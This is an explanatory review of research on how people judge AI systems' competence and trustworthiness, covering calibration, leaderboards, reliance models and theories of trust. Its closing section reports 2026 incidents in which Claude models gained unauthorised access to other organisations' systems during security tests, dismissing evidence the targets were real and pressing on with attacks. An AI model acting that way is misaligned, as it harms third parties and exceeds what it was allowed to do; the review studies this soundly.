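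In a second experiment, the researchers varied the model's stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and its explanation (long, short or none). Each of the 179 participants saw all nine combinations, spread over different questions, so the comparison does not depend on how lenient each participant was.

Participants gave higher probabilities when the model sounded surer, with a Bayes factor above 100 for each step up in confidence. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't, so it measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Participants also gave higher probabilities with long explanations than with short ones (a Bayes factor of 25), and with short ones than with none (above 100). For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one had 34.

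Long explanations did not help participants spot errors. Participants' AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one. Length may be a reasonable clue to a human partner's competence, since people find it hard to say much about a subject they don't know, but a language model can write just as much in support of a wrong answer.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to the problem. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so models may learn to give explanations that are more convincing than they should be.

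Wording can also make judgements more accurate. The researchers reanalysed their data using only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "not sure" when the probability was low. Here, participants estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An AI system whose wording always matched its internal probability might therefore get more accurate ratings, though no participant used such a system.

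### Can models state their own confidence accurately?

A system can only express doubt honestly if it has a good estimate of its chance of being right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models from 2024 and 2025 estimate this chance. The models answered questions on subjects such as science, reading comprehension and logic, and stated how likely they were to be right. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

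The models were most overconfident on hard tests, such as LSAT logic puzzles, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. In earlier work with Paul Healy, Don Moore, one of the researchers, had found the same pattern in people's estimates of their own quiz scores.

The researchers wanted to vary difficulty without changing the subject, so they asked the models to predict a person's age at death from sex and current age. The models also estimated the probability that each prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age at death, and the researchers calculated the true probabilities from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average estimate was 34%, while the true probability was about 10%.

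Across all the lifespan questions, the six ordinary chat models averaged 67% confidence and a 53% chance of being right. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, averaged 54% on both. Models can therefore be well calibrated, at least on this task, though newer ones may do better or worse.

The chat models overstated their confidence most on hard questions. This is a problem for people who rate an AI system by how sure it sounds, because hard questions are the ones they are least able to check.

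### Warmth and competence

People also judge whether a partner means well. Social psychologists call this warmth, which covers friendliness and trustworthiness, and treat warmth and competence as the two main dimensions of how people see each other. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, found both dimensions in impressions of AI across nine studies with 3,300 participants. When people described systems such as Siri or Netflix's film recommender in their own words, about 11% of what they wrote concerned competence and 9% concerned warmth.

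Participants rated systems as warmer when the systems' interests seemed to match people's. Their competence ratings depended partly on how independently a system acted. In the last study, 1,040 people played a game with an AI co-player. Some had to click a button before it would choose, while for others it started by itself. The button didn't affect how well the co-player chose, but participants rated the one that started by itself as more competent (3.68 versus 3.36 on a five-point scale). A competence rating therefore isn't quite the same as an estimate of how likely a partner is to succeed.

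In this game, each player received 10 tokens and could give some away, and each token given was worth five to the other player. Participants gave more in the first round if they had rated the co-player as warm. Their competence ratings predicted gifts only in the second round, and less strongly than warmth did.

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) reports earlier experiments using a game in which two players move around a room collecting coins. A player earns one point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. The AI players were either selfish or considerate, and some made random moves half the time. Participants strongly preferred the players they rated as warm. To the researchers' surprise, the more competent a player seemed, the less participants liked it.

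This may be because, under the rules of the game, a skilful selfish player takes more of a participant's coins than a clumsy selfish player does. Participants preferred the clumsy selfish player.

Competence seems to matter more when people use an AI system as a tool. In *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 178 people to rate a language model they knew. The table compares the results with those from the games. A multiplier such as ×2.23 means that one extra point on the rating multiplies the odds by 2.23. The last two rows give standardised coefficients.

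| What the ratings predict | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to an AI co-player, first round | ×1.16 | no reliable relation |
| Preferring one AI player to another in the coin game | ×2.23 | ×0.78 |
| Choosing to play another round with the AI player | ×2.10 | no reliable relation |
| Intending to keep using a language model | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Liking a language model | 0.41 | 0.27 |

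The studies in these rows differ in how well they deal with rater effects. In the second row, each participant rated all four AI players and compared them in pairs, so a participant's general leniency cancels out. In the third, each participant met only one AI player. Someone who rated it as warm and chose to play again may have been reacting to that player or may be friendly to any partner. Wu and colleagues collected ratings, intentions and liking in the same questionnaire, so people who give high numbers to everything would produce positive coefficients throughout. This habit could not explain why competence predicts intended use better than warmth does, or why warmth is the better predictor of liking.

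Wu and colleagues also had 207 people rate language models and "most people they had encountered." The models scored higher on competence (5.16 against 4.81 out of 7) and about the same on warmth. Each person rated both, so raters' general leniency does not explain the difference in competence either.

### What preference leaderboards show

Some of the best-known rankings of AI models come from users' preferences. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A standard way to turn such votes into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model X beats model Y is

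p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − y)))

This is the Rasch formula with a rival model's strength in place of the question's difficulty. Comparing two answers to the same request removes two of the problems with ratings. A voter's severity applies to both answers, so it cancels out, and neither model gets an easier request than the other.

Morabito and colleagues argue that such leaderboards partly measure how well companies manage expectations. Their experiment supports this claim better for satisfaction surveys and ratings inside a product, where users know or think they know which model they are using. In blind voting, people can't favour a model for its reputation unless they recognise its style. They acknowledge this limit and recommend that anyone who collects ratings either hide the model's identity or measure what users expected.

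Their results also suggest that public rankings are informative about competence. They used such rankings to order the models within each family, and the higher-ranked models produced better messages and acronyms. The models were far apart, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, so the results provide little evidence about models ranked next to each other.

Hiding the models' names doesn't stop style from affecting votes. If voters like long, confident answers, a model that writes them gains votes on every request. Suppose X and Y are right equally often, but X's style is worth 0.4 units to the average voter. X will win 60% of the votes and rank higher. Voters can correct for this only if they can tell which answer is right, and participants who read the explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Seeing two answers side by side may help a little,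 because if they disagree, at least one is wrong.

A leaderboard score is also relative, like the other scales without a natural zero, so a model can win most of its votes against weak rivals and still be wrong half the time. It averages over whatever requests the voters happened to make, which hides differences between tasks that matter to Nadia. If she wants a joke to open her quiz, votes from people who read the jokes are close to a direct measure of what she is looking for, but she can learn little about whether a model knows how many moons Neptune has from voters who didn't know the answer themselves.

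## What acceptance of AI advice reveals about judged competence

Ratings of an AI system partly reflect the person giving them, which is one reason to study what people do with a system instead of what they say about it. Researchers can observe whether people accept advice without asking them anything, and people have more reason to be careful when a mistake has consequences for them. What people say and what they do also differ considerably. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system explained only 18% of the variance in how far they followed its advice.

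Whether people accept advice depends partly on how competent the adviser seems, but also on how confident they are in their own answer, how much effort it would take to check the advice, and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Same behaviour, different beliefs

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, combine these influences in a model of a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. The simplest case is a worker who cannot spot the system's mistakes, and so has no reason to check. Her two options are worth

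doing the task herself = b × q − l × (1 − q) − c

handing it over = b × p − l × (1 − p)

Here q is her chance of success, p is the system's, b is what she gains from success, l is what she loses from failure, and c is the effort of doing the task.

Suppose Nadia gains 8 points from a success, loses 6 from a failure and has a 75% chance of succeeding by herself, as in one of Huang and colleagues' illustrations. Suppose also that the effort of doing the task takes 2 points off her total. Doing it herself is then worth 2.5 points on average. If she thinks the system has a 65% chance of succeeding, handing the task over is worth 3.1 points, so she hands it over even though she believes she is more likely to succeed.

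The two options are equally good when p is about 61%. If Nadia puts the system's chance at 62% and Tom, who is otherwise in the same position, puts it at 99%, both will hand over every task, and nobody could tell from their behaviour that they disagree. If both lowered their estimates by 2 points, Nadia would take back all her tasks and Tom would change nothing. Huang and colleagues show that abrupt switches like Nadia's are a general feature of their model, even when workers can check the system's output.

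An experimenter could learn more by changing the stakes. Suppose now that people lose 1 point for checking, which catches every mistake. Nadia expects the system to be wrong 38% of the time, and Tom expects 1%. If they would lose 2 points for an uncaught mistake, neither should check, and if they would lose 200, both should. If they would lose 20, only Nadia should check, because her expected loss from not checking is 7.6 points and Tom's is 0.2. Asking people to bid for AI help, as Anthis and colleagues did, also fixes the stakes.

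Self-confidence is harder to control. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Someone who saw only the rejections might conclude that these people had a low opinion of the AI.

A person can also accept advice at the right rate without being able to tell good advice from bad. If a system is right 80% of the time and Nadia accepts 80% of its advice, she may be accepting all the good advice and none of the bad, or she may be choosing at random which advice to accept. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates the loss from relying on AI too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell cases apart.

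### Catching a ball with an artificial partner

*How do people incorporate advice from artificial agents when making physical judgments?* (Brockbank, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a partner's record affects how people treat its advice. In an online video game, a ball was launched from a point on a circle, and 244 participants tried to catch it by placing a paddle where it would land. On each of 96 trials, an artificial partner first suggested a position, which participants could accept or change before seeing whether they had caught the ball.

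Each participant had one of four partners. The reliable partner's suggestions were typically about 10 degrees off and would have caught the ball about 80% of the time. The unreliable partner's suggestions were about 48 degrees off and would have caught it about 20% of the time. The improving partner started out as bad as the unreliable one and was as good as the reliable one by the last 12 trials, while the worsening partner did the opposite.

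Participants caught 56% of the balls in the first 12 trials and 83% in the last 12. They often moved the paddle, even with the reliable partner, so they did not simply defer to it. They did not ignore the suggestions either, since their final positions erred toward the suggestion, on average, with all four partners.

These results alone can't show what participants thought of their partners, because a partner that makes bigger errors gives people more to correct. Brockbank and colleagues therefore had all four partners make the same error on one trial in every 12. The suggestion on these trials was about 16 degrees from the landing point, fairly close but too far away to catch the ball. Participants did not know that these trials were special. If they had responded only to the suggestion, they would have responded the same way to all four partners.

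The same bad suggestion misled participants more when their partner had a good record. Those with the reliable partner accepted it more often than those with the unreliable partner (p = 0.01) or the improving one (p = 0.003), and when they did move the paddle, they moved it less far. Participants with the unreliable or improving partner moved it by about the right distance, while those with the worsening partner, which had started out well, moved it too little.

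It makes sense to give a reliable partner more weight. If both people's errors follow a bell curve and are independent, the best weight for the partner's suggestion is

weight = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (partner's error)²)

where each error is the typical size of that person's or partner's mistakes. If Nadia's own guesses are typically 15 degrees off, she should give the reliable partner a weight of 0.69 and the unreliable one a weight of 0.09. Suppose her own guess is exactly right and the partner's suggestion is 16 degrees off. She will then place the paddle about 11 degrees off with the reliable partner and about 1 degree off with the unreliable one.

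But a weight of 0.69 would also be right for someone who thinks her own guesses are off by 30 degrees and the partner's by 20. Compared with Nadia, she has a lower opinion of both the partner and herself. In the experiment, participants with a reliable partner may have had less practice placing the paddle and so less confidence in their own guesses. Brockbank and colleagues did not measure this confidence. The equal-error trials rule out the quality of the current suggestion as an explanation, but they can't fully separate beliefs about the partner from beliefs about oneself.

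Participants corrected the improving partner more than the worsening one, even though the two were equally good on average. Brockbank and colleagues suggest that early trials may have influenced participants more than later ones, but they say this needs confirmation. Colombatto and Fleming also found that an algorithm's early accuracy affected later judgements of it.

After the game, participants said how often they had moved the paddle and how often they would expect to in another 96 rounds. Those with the worsening partner expected to move it more often in future. Those with the improving partner did not expect to move it less often, perhaps because they had not noticed the improvement or now preferred to place the paddle themselves. Participants who expected to intervene more tended to report less trust in the partner's ability to catch the ball, but the correlation (−0.51) was not strong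 enough for either measure to replace the other.

### When only the final answer is visible

In the ball game, researchers could see every change participants made to a suggestion. In ordinary use, an AI system's answer is often on the screen from the start, and only the final decision is recorded. If Nadia gives the same answer as the system, she may have taken its advice or known the answer anyway.

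Researchers often avoid this problem by asking people for an answer first, then showing them the advice and counting how often they switch when the two differ. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this method where possible. For studies that did not record a first answer, it estimates switching by comparing people who saw the advice with a separate group who did not.

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, instead estimate what each person would have answered alone. Their 60 participants identified objects in distorted photographs, choosing from 16 labels such as "clock" and "bear". They had AI advice on the screen for three-quarters of the 256 images and worked alone on the rest. An IRT model used the unaided answers to estimate each person's ability and each image's difficulty, and from these t, the chance that a given person would have identified a given image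 correctly without help. If s is the probability that she switches to the system's answer when it differs from her own, then

P(agreeing with right advice) = t + (1 − t) × s

P(agreeing with wrong advice) = u + (1 − u) × s, where u = (1 − t) / 15

Here u is the chance that she would have made the same mistake on her own as the system did. Under the model's assumptions, her mistakes are spread evenly over the 15 wrong labels.

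For example, if t is 60% and Nadia switches half the time, she will agree with the system 80% of the time when it is right and 51% of the time when it is wrong. She switches equally often whether its advice is right or wrong, so the difference comes from what she already knew. Someone who looked only at agreement might mistakenly think she was good at spotting the system's mistakes.

Participants switched to the system's answer more often when they were unsure and when the system showed more confidence. Tejeda and colleagues gave different participants systems that were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. Participants relied more on the more accurate systems, although nobody had told them how accurate the systems were. They could learn this because they saw the correct label after every image.

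To check the method, the researchers had another 75 people answer before they saw any advice. Their actual switching followed the same overall pattern as the estimates, though the rates differed somewhat. The method still depends on people working out their own answer when the system's is already in front of them. If Nadia glances at the suggested label and barely looks at the picture, the model will treat some of the answers she copied as ones she knew, and it will underestimate her reliance.

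Tejeda and colleagues also report that the average strategy with each system was more accurate than 87% to 97% of possible strategies. This is a fairly weak test because the comparison strategies were random, and some would follow the system when its confidence is low and ignore it when its confidence is high.

Even an accurate estimate of switching describes only reliance, which several kinds of belief or feeling could produce. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* treats decisions to rely on AI as the result of hidden states of trust, which emotion can influence, rather than of a cost-benefit calculation. *Mix and Match* looks for different types of decision-maker in the data instead of assuming an average user.

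### Trust that changes with each result

Tejeda and colleagues estimated how much people relied on a system over a whole session, but not how that reliance developed. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model trust as it changes from one result to the next. They represent it with a beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined to the range from 0 to 1, whose average is

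trust = S / (S + F)

S stands for good experience and F for bad. Each success adds a fixed amount to S, and each failure adds a fixed, possibly larger, amount to F.

Suppose Nadia starts with the equivalent of 8 successes and 2 failures, so her trust is 0.80. She counts each new success as 1 and each new failure as 3. One failure lowers her trust to 8/13, or 0.62. She then needs 12 successes in a row to return to 0.80, because 20/25 is 0.80.

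Even if a success and a failure each had a weight of 1, a failure would lower her trust from 0.80 to 0.73, while a success would raise it only to 0.82, because she already expected success.

If failures do count for more, the effect never wears off. With these weights, Nadia's trust in a system that succeeds 80% of the time will eventually settle at

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3) = 0.57

If 0.57 is her estimate of the success rate, she is badly calibrated. But she may know that the rate is 80% and report low trust because failures harm her more than successes help her, and the formula does not distinguish between these cases.

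Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones detected threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did. The model used each person's first 10 reports and one in every 10 after that to predict the others. Its typical error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two earlier models. The model did not fit everyone, since some people's trust swung widely and four reported very low trust almost throughout.

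The test measured participants' reported trust, so it does not show whether they acted on the drones' warnings as the model would predict. Guo and Yang's model also treats all failures alike, so a failure on a hard task lowers trust as much as a failure on an easy one. A judge who reasons as in item response theory would learn little from a failure on a hard task.

### From one robot task to another

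A single trust value also can't represent someone who trusts a robot to carry a bottle but not to follow a person through a room. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) studied how trust carries over between such tasks. The 32 participants sorted 12 tasks by type and difficulty, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to do three of them. After watching it either succeed or fail at two tasks, they rated their trust in it for the same three again. One version of the experiment used a real household robot and another a simulated self-driving car.

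After the household demonstrations, participants' trust in the robot for a task they had watched differed by an average of 0.28 points from their trust in it for another task of the same type, and by 1.78 points from their trust in it for a task of a different type. The demonstrations also changed trust more for tasks of the same type as the one watched than for tasks of a different type.

After participants saw a success, their trust carried over more to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving version, trust in the car for a task they had seen it do differed by 1.25 points from trust for an easier task, and by 2.43 points from trust for a harder one. The Rasch formula implies the same pattern, since a performer who can do a hard task can probably do an easy one. After a failure, distrust seemed to carry over more to harder tasks, but the evidence was weaker.

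Soh and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted the robot in general. Their answers correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same type and difficulty as the ones they had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of a different type. General trust would therefore be a much poorer guide to whether someone would hand the robot an unfamiliar type of task than a familiar one.

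In one of the researchers' models, a result on one task affects trust in another according to how similar the tasks are:

similarity = exp(−distance²)

The model learns the distances between tasks from the words that describe them. Two tasks at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.78, so a success at one strongly affects trust in the robot at the other, while tasks at a distance of 2 have a similarity of 0.02. Models of this kind predicted trust in the robot at new tasks better than earlier models with a single trust value. The participants saw only two demonstrations and had little to lose if the robot failed, so the study shows how they generalised from a few results, but not what they would do in a job where failures matter.

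### Algorithm aversion

People sometimes reject advice from a system they have seen do well. As Qi and Wang (2026) recount in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster, a pattern that became known as algorithm aversion. A widely noted 2019 paper reported the opposite, that people preferred advice from algorithms.

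Newer evidence suggests that favouring AI and resisting it are both common. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies by Jackson Lu and colleagues, covering more than 82,000 reactions. People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than humans and that the task did not call for personal treatment. For example, they tended to favour it for detecting fraud and resist it for therapy and job interviews.

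Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The difference is small. If reactions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reaction to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen reaction to the alternative about 44% of the time. They also argue that resistance to AI is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

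A person can refuse an AI system's help while thinking highly of its skill. A patient may believe that a system diagnoses most people better than her doctor does and still choose the doctor. She may want a human to listen to her, in which case her choice doesn't show how competent she thinks the system is. Or she may think the system would overlook what is unusual about her case. She is then judging its competence, but at a narrower task than the one a researcher might have in mind.

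### Working well with an AI system

Chatbot users have to explain what they need as well as accept good advice. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. They used item response theory to separately estimate each person's ability to work alone and with AI, while allowing for the difficulty of the problems.

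Solving problems alone and solving them with AI were distinct abilities, so the best solo problem-solvers were not always the best at working with AI. On average, GPT-4o raised people's success rate by 29 percentage points, and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. People with lower solo ability gained the most, though those with higher solo ability still did best overall.

Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at inferring others' perspectives did better with AI, but no better alone. They attribute this to an ability to infer what the AI system knows and adapt to it. If they are right, judging an AI partner's competence well leads to better results. But they measured whether people solved the problems, which is only indirect evidence of how people judged the system. People who are good at taking others' perspectives may instead write clearer requests. Asking participants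 to predict which problems the system would solve could separate the two explanations.

Other data also suggest that the user makes a large difference. In *ChatBench*, people worked through 396 questions from the MMLU test in conversation with one of two language models. The models' accuracy when answering alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used them.

### When a better system leads to worse results

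An improved AI system can leave users who overrate it worse off, as in the example of Nadia's donation to charity. Qi and Wang show the same for a worker who has a fixed number of hours, C. She spends t₀ hours setting up each project, the AI system attempts it, and she then spends t hours checking and correcting the result. The number of projects that succeed is

successes = (1 − exp(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t₀)

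Here s is the scale of the AI system, for example how much computing power went into it, and α measures how well scale translates into success at this kind of project. Without correction, the system succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−αs). More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects.

The worker knows the system's scale but may misjudge α. The table gives an example for a worker who has 100 hours, needs 1 hour to set up each project, and thinks α is twice its true value.

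| System's actual success rate | Rate the worker believes | Hours of checking per project | Successful projects | Successful projects if she judged the rate correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.15 | 32 | 32 |
| 18% | 33% | 0.53 | 34 | 35 |
| 29% | 50% | 0 | 29 | 38 |
| 50% | 75% | 0 | 50 | 50 |

When the system's success rate rises from 18% to 29%, the worker stops checking, and her successful projects fall from 34 to 29, fewer than she would complete without AI. Underestimating the system does less harm here. If she thought the 29% system succeeded only 16% of the time, she would check too much but still complete almost 38 projects. The model shows that such losses are possible, but not how often they occur.

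Here too, different beliefs can lead to the same behaviour. With these numbers, a worker who believes that the system succeeds at least half the time will not check at all. An employer could estimate a belief below 50% from the time she spends checking, but could not tell a belief of 50% from one of 99%.

Experience may not correct a wrong belief, because people often see only part of the evidence. Qi and Wang note that decision-makers typically find out whether an AI system was right only when they follow its advice. Someone who distrusts the system and ignores it may never learn that it is good. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes the opposite problem in a simulation where people learn the truth about the AI only when they check it. Those who trust it too much to check get noisier and overly favourable evidence.

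Correcting people's beliefs may not change what they do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes research in which warnings changed people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. Making AI advice harder to use changed how much people relied on it, but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

### Doctors, radiologists and judges

Professionals know their tasks better than most experiment participants know theirs, but their reasons for accepting or rejecting advice are just as hard to identify. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians planned patients' care and then reviewed an AI system's recommendations. They left 22.1% of their plans for familiar primary care cases unchanged, but only 7.5% of their plans for specialist cases.

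The physicians may have been less confident in their own judgement on specialist cases. Their plans for these cases also had more room for improvement, since the plans followed only 30% of the relevant guidelines before the physicians saw the recommendations and 60% afterwards. Physicians must also consider time and money, so they may leave out a recommended test without thinking the system is wrong.

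*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines how radiologists used an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lungs. Their disagreement with the tool fell sharply at first, then levelled off, but persisted even after years of use. They accepted the tool's negative results more readily than its positive ones.

The radiologists could have shown this difference even if they thought the tool was equally good at finding embolisms and ruling them out. Suppose 10% of patients have an embolism, and the tool correctly classifies 90% of the patients who have one and 90% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 patients, it will correctly clear 810 and wrongly clear 10, so a negative result is right about 99% of the time. It will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 90, so a positive result is right only half the time. A radiologist who knew exactly how accurate the tool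 was should still question many more of its positive results than its negative ones.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts from older computer systems, depending on the study. It argues that developers should treat overrides as information about what doctors prefer for a particular patient, and not just as system failures. An alert may correctly identify a risk that the doctor has already considered, so even a high override rate is weak evidence that doctors think the alerts are inaccurate.

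*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes an experiment in which judges followed a tool's recommendations 70% of the time. The tool, called the PSA, scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The 70% figure does not show how much the judges relied on the PSA, because they would have made many of the same decisions without it. Their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges who had not seen the recommendations.

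The review also describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. Such a judge may override a recommendation even though she thinks the algorithm uses its own data better than she could. Other judges had the same extra information and did worse than the algorithm, so being able to override it helped only those who knew when to do so.

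## What competence judgements leave out of trust

People sometimes reject advice from an adviser they consider competent because they doubt the adviser's motives. Most models of competence judgement have no term for this doubt, though a few infer a partner's helpfulness together with their knowledge. Theories of trust usually treat doubt about motives as central.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not anyone can monitor or control that party. They base trust on three beliefs about the other party:

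- *Ability* is skill in a particular area. People may trust a technician to analyse data but not to phone an important customer.
- *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

A lack of ability, benevolence or integrity can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee deciding whether to tell a mentor about her mistakes. A skilled and honest mentor with no attachment to her might use the information to help the company in a way that harms her. A well-meaning mentor who doesn't know how the company works might damage her career by telling the wrong person.

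Being able to predict what someone will do isn't enough to trust them either. If a boss always punishes people who bring her bad news, her employees can predict her reaction, so they don't want to tell her.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapt these ideas to machines such as autopilots. They treat trust as an attitude that rests on the machine's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). The first two columns of the table show how they match these to the three beliefs about people.

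| Trust in people | Trust in automation | What Nadia might ask about an AI system | Do competence models cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | How often is it right about astronomy? | Yes |
| Integrity | Process | Does it look facts up or make them up? | Only through its effect on results |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Whose interests did its makers have in mind? | Rarely |

The second row is a loose match, because an autopilot's method can suit the flight even if the autopilot has no principles. When an AI system decides how to carry out a task, Nadia may want to know both whether its method works and whether it stays within limits she cares about.

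Competence models cover the first row in some detail, since they can represent a partner's ability on each topic separately. Warmth ratings give some information about the third row, but they record an impression of a partner and don't predict what the partner will do when its interests conflict with the user's.

### When reliability may be enough

Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to parties that people perceive as acting with a will of their own, and Lee and See acknowledge that automation has no intentions. If an AI system is a tool without intentions, like a thermometer, Nadia may need to know only how often it works, and not whether it means well.

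A more general argument for this view is that a system's aims can affect Nadia only through what it does. If she knew how often its output would serve her in the situation she has in mind, learning about its aims would add nothing. Asking people whether software is benevolent might also produce meaningless answers, because they have to treat the software as a person to answer.

Lee and See reply that automation embodies its designers' intentions. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of Nadia's astronomy questions correctly, and she then asks it to recommend a hotel. If the company that runs the chatbot earns a commission from one hotel chain, the chatbot's record on astronomy is a poor guide to the quality of its hotel advice. A record of its hotel recommendations would help, but only if she could tell which of them were good.

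The argument from reliability is therefore sound when a system's record comes from the same kind of use as the current one and the user can see its mistakes. A calculator meets both conditions. When people use a system in new situations, their beliefs about its aims help them decide how far its record applies.

### Studies that measure the parts separately

In studies of trust between people, researchers have measured all three beliefs that Mayer and colleagues describe. In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) followed employees' trust in their top managers for 14 months. Trust rose after the company introduced an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable. Beliefs about the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity statistically accounted for the link between employees' views of the system and their trust.

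Studies of AI have divided trust differently. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) gave each of 410 Americans 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could switch to it. The advice came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves.

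Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness and fear. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

When the advice differed from their own answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often, by about 3 percentage points for every 10 points on the scale, while those who attributed more experience to it switched slightly less often.

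One would expect this result if perceived ability is what matters for factual advice. But the study did not measure perceived aims, and someone who thinks that ChatGPT can feel happiness or resentment may think it has good aims, bad aims or none. The researchers also did not assign beliefs about ChatGPT's feelings at random, so something else, such as enthusiasm for technology, could have raised both the intelligence ratings and the switching.

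The results also depended on how the researchers measured trust. Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow it more often (−0.10).

Beliefs about a partner's aims can also affect judgements of its competence. In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, participants talked to the same chatbot after reading that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Those who perceived a caring motive rated both its trustworthiness and its performance higher. Because this comparison groups participants by the motive they perceived rather than the one they read about, a halo effect could explain the result.

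*COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) comes closer to measuring two kinds of trust. *Cognitive trust* is willingness to rely on a chatbot for information and as a teammate. *Affective trust* is willingness to be vulnerable with it because one feels emotionally close to it, for example by telling it something private. The researchers had a language model write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot behaved like a companion, such as by claiming to have emotions or calling the user "my darling". People then read the conversations and rated the chatbots.

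| Effect of companion-like behaviour | 628 people in the US | 3,646 people in four countries |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | −0.13 (p < 0.01) | −0.04 (p = 0.04) |
| Affective trust | −0.06 (p = 0.06) | −0.03 (p = 0.04) |

Companion-like behaviour slightly lowered both kinds of trust. In the first sample, only the fall in cognitive trust was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the behaviour affected the two differently. In the larger sample, the effects were almost the same size. The chatbot's claims to have a relationship with the user lowered both kinds of trust.

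The participants were also reading other people's conversations, and did not know that these were simulated. Someone who finds "my darling" off-putting in a stranger's chat might react differently after months with the same chatbot. Affective trust is also closer to intimacy than to a belief about a system's aims, so Nadia may be sure that a system is on her side and still not want to tell it her secrets.

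### Capable systems, reckless conduct

Several incidents in 2026 showed that highly capable AI systems can still act in untrustworthy ways. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

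The assessment found that the models' reasoning was biased, because they tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and that they were reckless, because they kept pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm. Neither fault is a lack of skill. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run, and less able ones would probably have failed to get into the systems.

Two of the models were about equally capable, so a competence model would assign them about the same ability, but they behaved differently. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, whereas Claude Mythos 5 did not stop. When researchers re-ran parts of the Claude Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, it usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The difference between the two may be smaller than it looks, though, because the research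 model continued its attack in most re-runs of its own incident.

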